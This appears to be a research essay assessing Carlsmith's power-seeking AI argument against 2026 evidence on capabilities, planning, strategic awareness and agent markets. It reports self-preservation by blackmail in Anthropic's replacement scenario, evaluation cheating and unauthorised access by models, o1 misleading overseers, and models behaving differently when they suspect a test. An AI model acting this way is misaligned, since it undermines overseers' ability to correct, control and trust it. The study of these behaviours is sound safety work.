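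The two studies are compatible. Both found that AI can change people's views in a conversation about the subject. Velez and colleagues' result suggests that AI is less able to do this with arguments slipped into conversations about other things, at least in the form they tried. It is unclear from their study whether a person would have done better under the same conditions.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI conducted the whole conversation without help, so it fully automated that task. But researchers had recruited and paid the audience, chosen the subject and written the AI's instructions. The AI did not have to get voters to spend 14 minutes discussing tax policy with a stranger, which is a large part of a campaigner's job.

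### Engineering and paid work

The best-known measure of AI's engineering ability is METR's time horizon, used here to mean the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. In November 2026, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, according to a news report on METR's update (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Between 2019 and 2025, it had doubled about every seven months.

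The pace has surprised people who follow it closely. Ajeya Cotra, whose model Carlsmith relied on in 2021, now works at METR. In January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, she guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance of staying below about 40. By early March a model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is near the top of her range, although METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

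The estimates have become much less precise as they have grown. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The November update added far longer tasks, but timing people on those takes even more time and money.

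Some models also cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon METR reported for the model would have depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not show that AI beats the best engineers. It rates tasks by how long a skilled professional needs to do them, and a model with a one-week horizon fails about half of week-long tasks. AI's clearest wins over experts are on narrower problems with a fixed score. Kirgis and colleagues list several, including one in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline.

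AI has progressed just as fast on paid work, where it is compared with ordinary professionals. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators count how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects (Mazeika et al., 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

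A 16-fold rise in thirteen months is remarkable, but the agent still falls short of the freelancer on most projects, and matching the freelancer is a lower standard than beating the best one. A client who used Fable 5.2 for every project would need someone competent to identify the two in five that were good enough.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its overall index of AI ability. The tests reflect one small employer's idea of good work, but they included the newest models available.

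People work faster with these models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 while trying to speed up a training program. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours of their own time as the others did in eight. This was a 1.8-fold speedup, but the task still took hours of human work.

Nearly all of these results concern work done on a computer, most of it software. Strength in one area also doesn't guarantee strength in another. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra leads other models on mathematics benchmarks but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. There is much less evidence about other kinds of engineering. OpenAI's launch post for Astra includes demonstrations with a circuit board and a car transmission,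 but they don't compare the model with human engineers. Nothing in these tests comes close to Garfinkel's 2021 example, the development of the International Space Station by thousands of people.

### Business, military and political strategy

No public experiment appears to have compared AI with leading human strategists at running real companies, campaigns or military operations on equal terms. Such an experiment would be hard to set up because a company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, luck plays a large part, and nobody can rerun an election with a different campaign manager. A simulation avoids these problems, but it rewards whatever its designers thought mattered, so winning it is weak evidence of real-world skill.

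Evidence that AI helps managers or officers does not show that it can do their work alone. An executive who makes better decisions after consulting a model may be supplying judgement the model lacks, as the programmers in METR's experiment may have been. To count as automation in Carlsmith's sense, the system would have to set the strategy, detect when it was failing and change it, with almost no human help.

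Indirect evidence suggests that AI does not yet outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested misjudged how much time and money they had, and stuck with unpromising approaches after reviewers had told them what was wrong. Strategy requires allocating resources well and knowing when to change approach. The models that METR evaluated could not design a test that its researchers found useful, a task similar to deciding what an organisation should do next, but on a smaller scale.

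AI may also improve more slowly at strategy than at mathematics or coding. Developers have improved models in those fields with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This training is harder to apply to strategy because a computer can check a proof or run a program in moments but can't check a five-year plan.

This argument has limits. Breaking into a company network takes many steps and choices among uncertain routes, and a good persuader has to decide which argument to try next. AI now does both very well. But these are tactical skills exercised over hours or less, and nobody was trying to stop the attacker in the network test. We can't infer much from either result about how a model would handle a rival company that changes its prices in response, or an army that moves at night.

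### Each task against the two tests

The table applies both parts of Carlsmith's capability condition to each kind of work. "Not shown" means the evidence doesn't include a suitable comparison, so AI might or might not pass one.

| Task | Main human comparison | Beats the best humans on some tasks? | Almost fully automates the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The best mathematicians, who had left the problems unsolved | Yes | Nearly, for proving or refuting a given statement; not for choosing questions |
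| AI research with a measurable goal | Experienced researchers with up to eight hours | Not shown, but it beats experienced researchers | Largely, once people have set the goal |
| Open-ended AI research | Authors of conference submissions | No | No; agents can write whole papers, but not good ones |
| Hacking | An estimate for one expert, on an easier network | Plausible, but not shown | Yes, in a simulation without defenders; not shown in real attacks |
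| Persuasion in text | Champion debaters and professional canvassers | Yes | Yes, for a single conversation; not for a campaign |
| Software engineering | Skilled professionals' working times, many of them estimated | Not shown, though it beats experts on some narrow problems | No |
| Freelance projects | Ordinary professionals | Not shown | No; 41.3 percent of projects reach the professional's standard |
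| Business, military and political strategy | None | Not shown | Not shown, and indirect evidence suggests not |

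## Do today's AI agents plan, and do they understand power?

Today's AI agents plan, by Carlsmith's fairly relaxed standard. They do better on hard problems when they have longer to think, and on some long tasks their actions are easiest to predict by asking what would achieve the goal. But their plans fail in ways that a competent person's would not. The evidence that they understand power is weaker. Language models can explain a great deal about what money, computers and being switched off involve, and in artificial tests in 2025 several of them used that information to choose their actions. Those tests are better evidence of what models can work out than of how they normally behave.

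### Garfinkel's test for planning

In 2021 it was unclear whether a language model could plan. Carlsmith's report mentioned, without endorsing it, the idea that any system trained hard enough might end up planning. Garfinkel, in his review, thought this was almost certainly wrong. A feedforward network passes information once from input to output, and if its weights are frozen, it has stopped learning. He couldn't see how such a network could plan, however large it was or however long it had been trained.

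Garfinkel said a system can get better at choosing actions by trying things in the real world and learning from the results, or by using a simulation to predict the results. He counted simulation as planning when it happens inside the system, as when AlphaGo works through possible sequences of moves. He counted it as learning when the robot hand Dactyl practised with a Rubik's cube in an external simulator.

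On this view, a planner must be able to improve at some tasks without new real experience. For example, someone with several errands to run will probably find a shorter route if they have a few minutes to think first. Extra time doesn't help a frozen feedforward network, because it processes the input once through the same steps and produces the same output.

Garfinkel allowed one exception, for recurrent networks, in which the state at each step can depend on the state at the step before. Such a network's behaviour could change, and perhaps improve, when it had more steps to think. He wasn't confident that this would lead to powerful planning. He thought the most relevant evidence would be models that did dramatically better with more time.

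Carlsmith replied, in comments on Garfinkel's review, that they had different concepts of planning. He cared about whether a system decides what to do by modelling the effects of its actions. He would call it planning if a network with frozen weights compared several possible actions and picked the best. He presumed that such a network could do whatever people do when they plan a trip.

They also disagreed about what planning adds. Garfinkel thought a learner with enough experience could do anything a planner can. A chess program that never looks ahead will still learn to protect its queen if it plays enough games. Carlsmith replied with the example of someone who lands on a new planet and has to build a working car from its strange materials by a deadline. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without predicting how the materials would behave.

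The example also suggests a way to apply Carlsmith's "close enough to predict" standard. A planner and a well-practised routine behave alike on a familiar task, but when the goal changes or something unexpected gets in the way, only the planner switches to whatever now serves the goal.

### What more time to think has done

The kind of evidence Garfinkel wanted began to appear in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, rose steadily as the model used more computing power to think. This improvement meets Garfinkel's condition because o1's weights stayed the same and it received no feedback during the exam.

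The best-known numbers from that release are weaker evidence. GPT-4o, an earlier model, solved 12 percent of the AIME problems and o1 solved 74 percent, but the models differed in training as well as in time to think. OpenAI also raised o1's score to 93 percent by generating 1,000 answers to each problem and using a separate scoring function to choose among them. That uses more computing power, but it is closer to making more attempts than to thinking longer about each one.

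Many models now have a setting for how much they reason. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes about five or six levels for each of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Anyone can therefore run something like Garfinkel's experiment by giving one model the same tasks at two levels. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) did this with 20 requests for new features in a web application called Fizzy.

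| Model | Success at default effort (%) | Success at highest effort tested (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 23 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 10 | 20 |
| Grok 4.6 | 15 | 17 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 12 | 17 |

OpenAI's models gained a lot from the extra effort, while most of the others gained little and Google's Gemini did slightly worse. With only 20 requests, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The extra effort roughly doubled the length of the runs and raised the total cost from about $2,250 to $4,100. A model that gained nothing might still plan, since its default setting may already have allowed all the thinking it could use.

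Results from coding agents are harder to interpret, though, because an agent that works for longer also runs more commands, sees more error messages and gets more chances to try again. Garfinkel would call some of that learning from real experience, even though the model's weights don't change. The exam results are therefore clearer evidence of planning in his sense, although coding is closer to what people use agents for.

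The same complication applies to hacking tests, and the gains from longer runs are large. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), working with Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as evaluators typically allow. With larger token budgets, models solved some tasks that no model had solved before. In a later study of seven benchmarks, larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

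Agents may waste some of their token budget, but some of this extra work seems to be necessary. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task with the time the task would take a person, and found that this minimum was higher for tasks that take people longer. AISI had tested this only on hacking and software engineering, and individual tasks varied a good deal around the trend.

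A sceptic could say that reasoning models have only learned a routine for filling a certain amount of time. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that stop improving when they reason for longer than they did in training from models that keep improving. For example, a model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a task during training might still be improving at a million tokens, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He argues that early reasoning models such as o1 stopped improving at roughly their training length, and that AI companies began to get past this only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields.

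If a model keeps improving when it works for much longer than it did in training, that is harder to explain as a memorised routine, because the model is using its time in a way it never practised. People outside the companies can't easily check this, because they usually don't know how long the model worked in training. Tillman also expects the effect to be strongest in mathematics and hacking, where a model can tell whether it is making progress. It may be much weaker in fields like business strategy, where progress is hard to recognise.

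Extra reasoning can also make a model's answer worse. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examines such cases and cites earlier work in which models reached a correct answer, kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. This is a practical problem, but people also abandon good plans after thinking about them for too long. Garfinkel's condition requires only that thinking time help with some tasks, and it clearly does.

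### Why writing things down supplies the recurrence

Garfinkel's doubt was about feedforward networks, and a language model is close to one when it produces a single token. It passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, adds the resulting token to the text, and starts again. What it has already written can therefore affect what it does next, even though its weights are frozen.

Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent*, explain how close this comes to real recurrence. Let h be the network's full internal state and o the token it outputs. A recurrent network computes its new state from the old one and the latest input x:

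h(t) = g(h(t − 1), x(t))

A language model computes its new state from the tokens it has already produced:

h(t) = g(o(t − 1), o(t − 2), …, o(t − k))

A token holds only part of the information in the state, which can be a serious limitation. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the previous two, so the next one is easy to find if you write down each number as you go. But if you write down only whether each number is greater than 1,000, you can't continue from your notes and may have to start again.

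A chain of thought solves much of this problem by putting the intermediate results into the text, where the model can read them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this approximates recurrence. A chain of thought helps most with tasks whose steps depend on each other, such as following a chess game, where you need the position after move 29 to work out the position after move 30.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows mathematically how much writing intermediate steps adds to what a transformer (the usual design for language models) can solve. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision must answer at once, it can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input. This class excludes checking whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. But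 if the transformer can write T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, provided its internal representations grow slowly with the length of the input.

This result shows what some setting of the weights could do, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce that setting. The paper's experiments suggest that training often can. Writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on problems such as repeated squaring, especially for models with few layers.

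So Garfinkel may have been right about a single pass through a frozen network, but today's systems aren't limited to a single pass. If there is a planner, it is the model together with its notes. This is compatible with Carlsmith's definition, which allows a planner to consist of parts that don't plan individually.

### Planning inside the model

Researchers have also looked for plans that models don't write down. This research matters to the narrower dispute between Garfinkel and Carlsmith about what a frozen network can do. Most of it uses rhyming couplets, because a poet who ignores the rhyme until the last word often can't find one that both rhymes and makes sense.

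In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found internal activity representing "rabbit", the rhyme it went on to use. They had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed.

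This is good evidence by the predictive standard, because when the researchers changed the goal, the model changed the words leading up to it to fit. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. When they inserted a planned word in 25 poems, the line ended with it about 70 percent of the time. Their method captures only part of what the model computes, so it may have missed some plans.

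Results from open models, which outside researchers can inspect freely, are more mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning that a model doesn't write out. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to it. The second condition matters because a model's output can be predictable without a plan, as when it prints 0, 2, 4, 6.

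Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model completed a sentence about someone who handles financial records, where choosing "an" over "a" depends on anticipating the word "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it should. When they strengthened the internal features for the planned word, models that had failed did much better, so the features were affecting the choice.

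Couplets were harder for the models. The larger Qwen models represented the rhyme in advance, and changing that representation often changed the final rhyme, but the models didn't reliably adapt the rest of the line to fit it. Even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several words ahead.

A larger model doesn't necessarily plan its rhymes ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity copied from a couplet with a different rhyme. Google's Gemma-3-27B then wrote the other couplet's rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. The largest Qwen and Llama models almost never did, so they weren't using the rhyme information at the line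 break. They seemed to keep referring back to the last word of the first line.

On average the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, so these are very short plans. They show that Garfinkel's doubt was too strong for at least some networks, but they are far simpler than Carlsmith's example of planning and taking a trip across a continent. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more than ordinary text prediction does, because a model trained with it must continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes, whereas in text prediction the previous word given to the model is always correct. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, so leading models may plan further ahead than these experiments suggest.

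### Long runs, lost goals and learned routines

An agent's behaviour over hours or days is closer to what Carlsmith had in mind. In the strongest example, OpenAI's two Astra models took over a simulated company network with no planted route to follow. An observer who treated the models as planners would have predicted that they would look for weaknesses, use each foothold to reach the next and try something else when an attempt failed, which is roughly what success on such a network requires. The network was a little like Carlsmith's unfamiliar planet, although the models' training data probably included a great deal about hacking.

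Assuming that agents plan is a less reliable way to predict their behavior in open-ended research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their main aims early and left much of the budget unspent, whereas an agent planning sensibly for a good paper would be expected to use its time and money to strengthen weak results. The agents may have been planning badly, or planning for an easier goal, such as producing something that looked like a finished paper.

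Studies from 2025 found more basic failures. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens per run. Some runs made money, but every model had others that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops of irrelevant behaviour from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

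In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure towards competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. As the text got longer, the models became more likely to repeat patterns already in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

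The repetition is stronger evidence against planning than the drift. Carlsmith's definition allows a planner's objectives to change, so an agent that drifts to a new objective may still be planning. But an agent that repeats an action because it took that action before is following a routine, and predictions based on its goals will fail. Both studies used models now well over a year old. Newer agents can finish much longer tasks, so they probably lose track less often.

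Learned routines don't rule out planning. Carlsmith points out that much human behaviour is closer to pulling a hand away from a hot stove than to planning a trip, and that all complex thinking is built from much simpler steps. The test is whether it is sometimes useful to predict the agent's actions from its goals and its beliefs about the world. Such predictions are usually useful for a current agent working on a well-defined task, but they are much less reliable for one that has been running for days with a vague goal.

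### Knowing about power and planning with that knowledge

Current language models can give reasonable answers to the questions in Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness. For example, they can explain that more computing power would let an agent run more experiments, and that an agent can't finish its task after someone turns it off.

Being able to answer isn't enough, because a model could have this knowledge and never use it to choose its own actions. Similarly, most of the models that Ma and Rui studied had information at the line break about the rhyme but didn't use it from that position.

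There is a good argument that a capable planner would use the knowledge. A language model doesn't keep separate stores of facts about computers, people and itself. When an agent plans how to finish a software project, it uses the same network that can explain what happens when a server is shut down. Garfinkel thought that if planning emerged from training, instead of being designed by engineers, it would probably be very hard to keep strategic awareness from developing in some circumstances. His example was a sophisticated autonomous weapon, which needs to predict the effects of its actions, including people's deaths. It would be hard to build one that could do this but couldn't predict that killing its overseer would keep it from being shut down.

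This argument makes strategic awareness likely, but the rhyming experiments are a reason not to assume it. Better evidence would come from cases in which an agent's actions depend on its understanding of power.

An agent can also pass Carlsmith's test without wanting power. Garfinkel described a couch potato who plays video games, runs errands and sometimes considers going to the gym but decides to stay in. This person makes plans and understands what money and influence can do. Carlsmith agreed that the couch potato is a strategically aware planner, and added that even he would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. Evidence that AI agents are mostly unambitious therefore doesn't suggest that they lack strategic awareness.

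### Tests with conflicting goals

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) describes the best-known test of how models act when their goals conflict with what people want. The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. In the main scenario, a model had a goal to pursue at a fictional firm and control of an email account there. It read messages showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and others showing that the executive was having an affair.

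Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between goals, the models rarely or never used blackmail.

To behave like this, a model has to recognize and combine three facts: its replacement would end its work on the goal, the executive can prevent the replacement, and the secret gives it leverage over the executive. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. This is planning based on an understanding of power over a person, and it is close to Carlsmith's example of trying to stop people from turning the system off.

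Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had already found in 2024 that a preview version of o1 sometimes misled its overseers in simple test settings. The forum post *OpenAI o1* points out that Apollo had prompted the model to misbehave, so the test measured what the model could do, not what it was inclined to do. That limit is important for estimating danger, but it matters less for assessing strategic awareness, which is an ability.

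A more recent example came from a test not designed to tempt the model. In Kryukov and colleagues' coding experiment, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash at first appeared to solve 37 percent of the requests, because it had used access not meant for the task to get help from another model and find the application's original code. After the researchers blocked this, it solved 17 percent. The agent had gained an extra resource and used it to pursue its goal. This is minor compared with gaining power over people, and it might have been a habit learned from training on similar tasks. Still, it is an example of the kind of reasoning that Carlsmith's question about computing power is meant to test for.

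### Contrived scenarios, role-play and models that recognise tests

Anthropic's scenario is contrived. The model learned within a few minutes that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible had a damaging secret, which would rarely happen in a real office. It also had few good ways to protect its goal. Anthropic acknowledged these limitations and said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96 percent figure is therefore almost no guide to how often an AI office assistant would blackmail someone.

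The artificial setting mostly doesn't matter, because a model that can work out how to use leverage there has the ability. But the setting also made the problem easy by putting the threat, the deadline and the secret into a short set of emails. Carlsmith's standard is about as much understanding as humans have, and people can often recognise a source of power that nobody has pointed out to them. The test shows that the models had some strategic awareness, but not that they met this standard.

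Alternatively, the models may have been playing a role. Their training data includes many stories about machines that resist being switched off, and a set of emails about a secret affair looks like the beginning of one. Carlsmith excludes systems that write out plans without using them to choose actions, but a model continuing a story in this test was also acting when it sent the message. By the predictive standard, role-playing makes no difference if the model chooses the same actions a schemer would.

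The difference would matter if the behaviour depended on the story. A model that is playing a role should stop scheming when the dramatic cues disappear, even if the threat to its goal remains. Anthropic's control runs don't settle this, because they removed most of the drama along with the threat and the conflict. A better test would keep the threat but make it an inconspicuous part of routine, realistic work.

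Models may also realise that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use, with 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. This is situational awareness, which differs from strategic awareness, but it shows that models had a fairly good picture of their own circumstances.

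That picture seems to affect what they do. In one version of Anthropic's experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent when it concluded that it was a test. If the model had just been role-playing, we would expect more blackmail when it thought the scenario was fictional, so this counts somewhat against role-play. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the runs were grouped by Claude's own conclusions, and those in which it suspected a test may have differed in other ways.

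If models behave better when they suspect a test, a low rate of bad behaviour could mean that a model has good values, that it recognised the test, or that it failed to see how power would help. Garfinkel's review suggests why good values and poor understanding can produce the same behaviour. He imagined an AI system that considers harming its user and correctly predicts the consequences, but rates the idea too poorly ever to act on it. Such a system would meet Carlsmith's criterion for strategic awareness but would never blackmail anyone. As developers train models not to behave as Claude Opus 4 did in 2025, tests of this kind will become less useful for measuring what models understand.

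Looking inside the models could help. Researchers changed a rhyme that a model had planned, and the rest of the line changed with it. In principle, they could do the same with an agent's representation of being shut down, or of having more computing power, and see whether its plans changed. Hanna and Ameisen think their methods could extend to such higher-level behaviour, for example to explain why a model made a particular suggestion, but they note that few researchers have tried this. Anthropic's researchers currently need a few hours to understand what happens inside a model given a prompt of a few dozen words, and an agent's plans can run to many thousands of words.

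## Did the expected incentives to build and deploy such agents appear?

Companies now have strong incentives to build AI agents. OpenAI and Meta both launched personal agents in September 2026, and within about six weeks more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's. But the incentives premise is about APS systems, which also understand power and outperform the best people at work that brings it. Everyday tasks like getting a refund on a television don't require such a system. The case for incentives to build full APS systems rests on companies building agents from general language models, which learn a good deal about people and power along with everything else.

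### Why Carlsmith expected incentives, and why he had doubts

Carlsmith assumed that people would want to automate powerful kinds of work. He gave three reasons to expect that they would do it with systems that plan and are strategically aware.

Carlsmith put most weight on how useful such agents would be. Planning helps most in complex, unfamiliar situations that allow little trial and error, such as running an experiment, selling a new product or fighting a war. Strategic awareness helps because a system working among people has to understand what is going on and how it can reach its goal. He thought planning could be useful even to a system that only makes predictions, since it would have to decide what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

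His next reason was that building a system that plans might be the most efficient way to automate a task, even one that doesn't require planning. Developers may have little training data for most useful tasks, so they might do better to train one general system that learns new tasks quickly than to automate each task separately. He added that it is hard to keep a system unaware of its strategic situation when training it on huge amounts of internet text.

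Finally, planning and awareness might arise as by-products. A system trained only to predict text might start to plan internally without its developers noticing. It might also infer something strategically important from information that looked harmless.

Carlsmith's doubts came partly from the track record, which he thought was quite poor, of a common argument that machines will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. Self-driving cars, for instance, managed without much understanding of the wider world, and translating languages and classifying proteins didn't seem to need planning. Developers might also avoid APS systems because they are dangerous or might themselves deserve moral concern.

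These doubts are compatible with there being many specialised tools, which Carlsmith expected in any case. In the scenarios where he thought the premise would be false, systems that fall short of APS are "basically the only game in town".

### The low estimates

Thorstad gave the incentives premise a probability of 20 percent and Nanda gave it 50 percent, but their main criticisms of the report only partly explain these figures. Thorstad asked how broad strategic awareness has to be. If it means understanding power about as well as a person does, one could easily doubt that many jobs require it, and 20 percent would be a natural estimate. Thorstad's later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, mentions financial and sociopolitical challenges as possible ways to attack the premise.

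Nanda thought Carlsmith, in discussing deployment, treated decision-makers as too rational in weighing pros and cons and neglected their biases. If anything, those biases are a reason to expect people to deploy systems they would be better off without, so they don't explain a low figure for incentives.

One of the anonymous reviewers, who also gave 50 percent, said demand for machine learning might slow down. This doubt is the easiest to check, and so far demand has not slowed.

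Dung claims in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* that if AI capable of disempowering humanity can be built, incentives and coordination problems will lead people to build it. This is much stronger than Carlsmith's premise, which leaves room for people to resist the incentives.

### Agents on the market

Software companies adopted agents early. OpenAI launched its coding agent, Codex, in May 2025. By the autumn of 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Codex could keep working in the cloud while the user's computer was asleep. It could also review proposed changes to a program, scan code for security flaws on a schedule and prepare fixes for people to check. In September OpenAI added a $500-a-month plan with more usage than its other individual plans. A month later it doubled the agent allowance on that plan and on the $100 plan, and cancelled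 a cut it had announced for the $200 plan. Running agents is expensive, so these changes suggest that OpenAI was competing hard for these customers.

Revenue from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, gives a better idea of the size of the market. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it put the agent's annualised revenue at more than $2.5 billion, about nine months after the product became generally available.

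Personal agents came later. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published on 8 September, presents Muse as an agent that helps people meet their goals and offers ideas unprompted. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that people had set up 10 million Muse accounts. Some of them may have tried Muse once and left, and Meta could advertise it to a very large existing audience.

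Meta's plans for making money from Muse are better evidence about incentives. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Meta intends to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Under this arrangement, a chatbot that recommended shoes would earn nothing if the user didn't buy them, so Meta would profit directly from making Muse better at completing tasks.

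OpenAI launched its rival product, Dots, on 29 September. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Individual users at first needed a plan costing at least $100 a month, but on 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20. For large organisations, Dots began as a test feature that was off by default, but OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that it was now on by default.

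Cost is the main financial obstacle. In November the head of ChatGPT's consumer business called the abilities behind Dots "compute-heavy" and said that bringing them to more people would require a breakthrough in efficiency. A month later OpenAI said it had made such a breakthrough. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. OpenAI still expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, and is struggling to reach its latest fundraising target. Its incentive to build agents therefore depends partly on profits it hopes to make later. That incentive would weaken if investors became unwilling to wait for those profits, even if customers still liked the product.

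### How much autonomy do people give agents?

Users decide what a dot may do alone, and dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks earlier is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Surveys from before these launches found many firms still trying agents out. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey of almost 2,000 people, 23 percent said their organisation was scaling up an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent said it had begun experimenting with agents. No more than 10 percent reported scaling agents in any single business function, such as marketing or IT. These figures don't measure how much freedom firms gave their agents.

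Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers more direct evidence because it uses records of what people did. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they had moved from approving every action to watching and intervening when something looked wrong. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73 percent of actions, and only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. The data cover one company's customers, and much of the activity was software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo.

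Carlsmith thought people might keep some sub-tasks for themselves, including oversight, and that this could be a useful check. But he expected pressure to remove people as the systems got faster, because waiting for slower humans would become a growing disadvantage. The behaviour of experienced Claude Code users fits that expectation, although they may simply have learned which jobs are safe to hand over. An approval button is a weak check if people press it without reading. As Carlsmith noted, if the person's part doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole system does, it may not matter whether a human or a machine performs it.

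### Which reason best explains what happened?

The best explanation is that companies built agents because agents were useful, and that the available techniques shaped what kind they built. Developers began with models trained to predict text, then used reinforcement learning to improve them at long tasks and connected them to tools such as browsers, email and programming software. Companies chose to pay for this expensive further training because customers wanted finished work as well as advice about how to do it.

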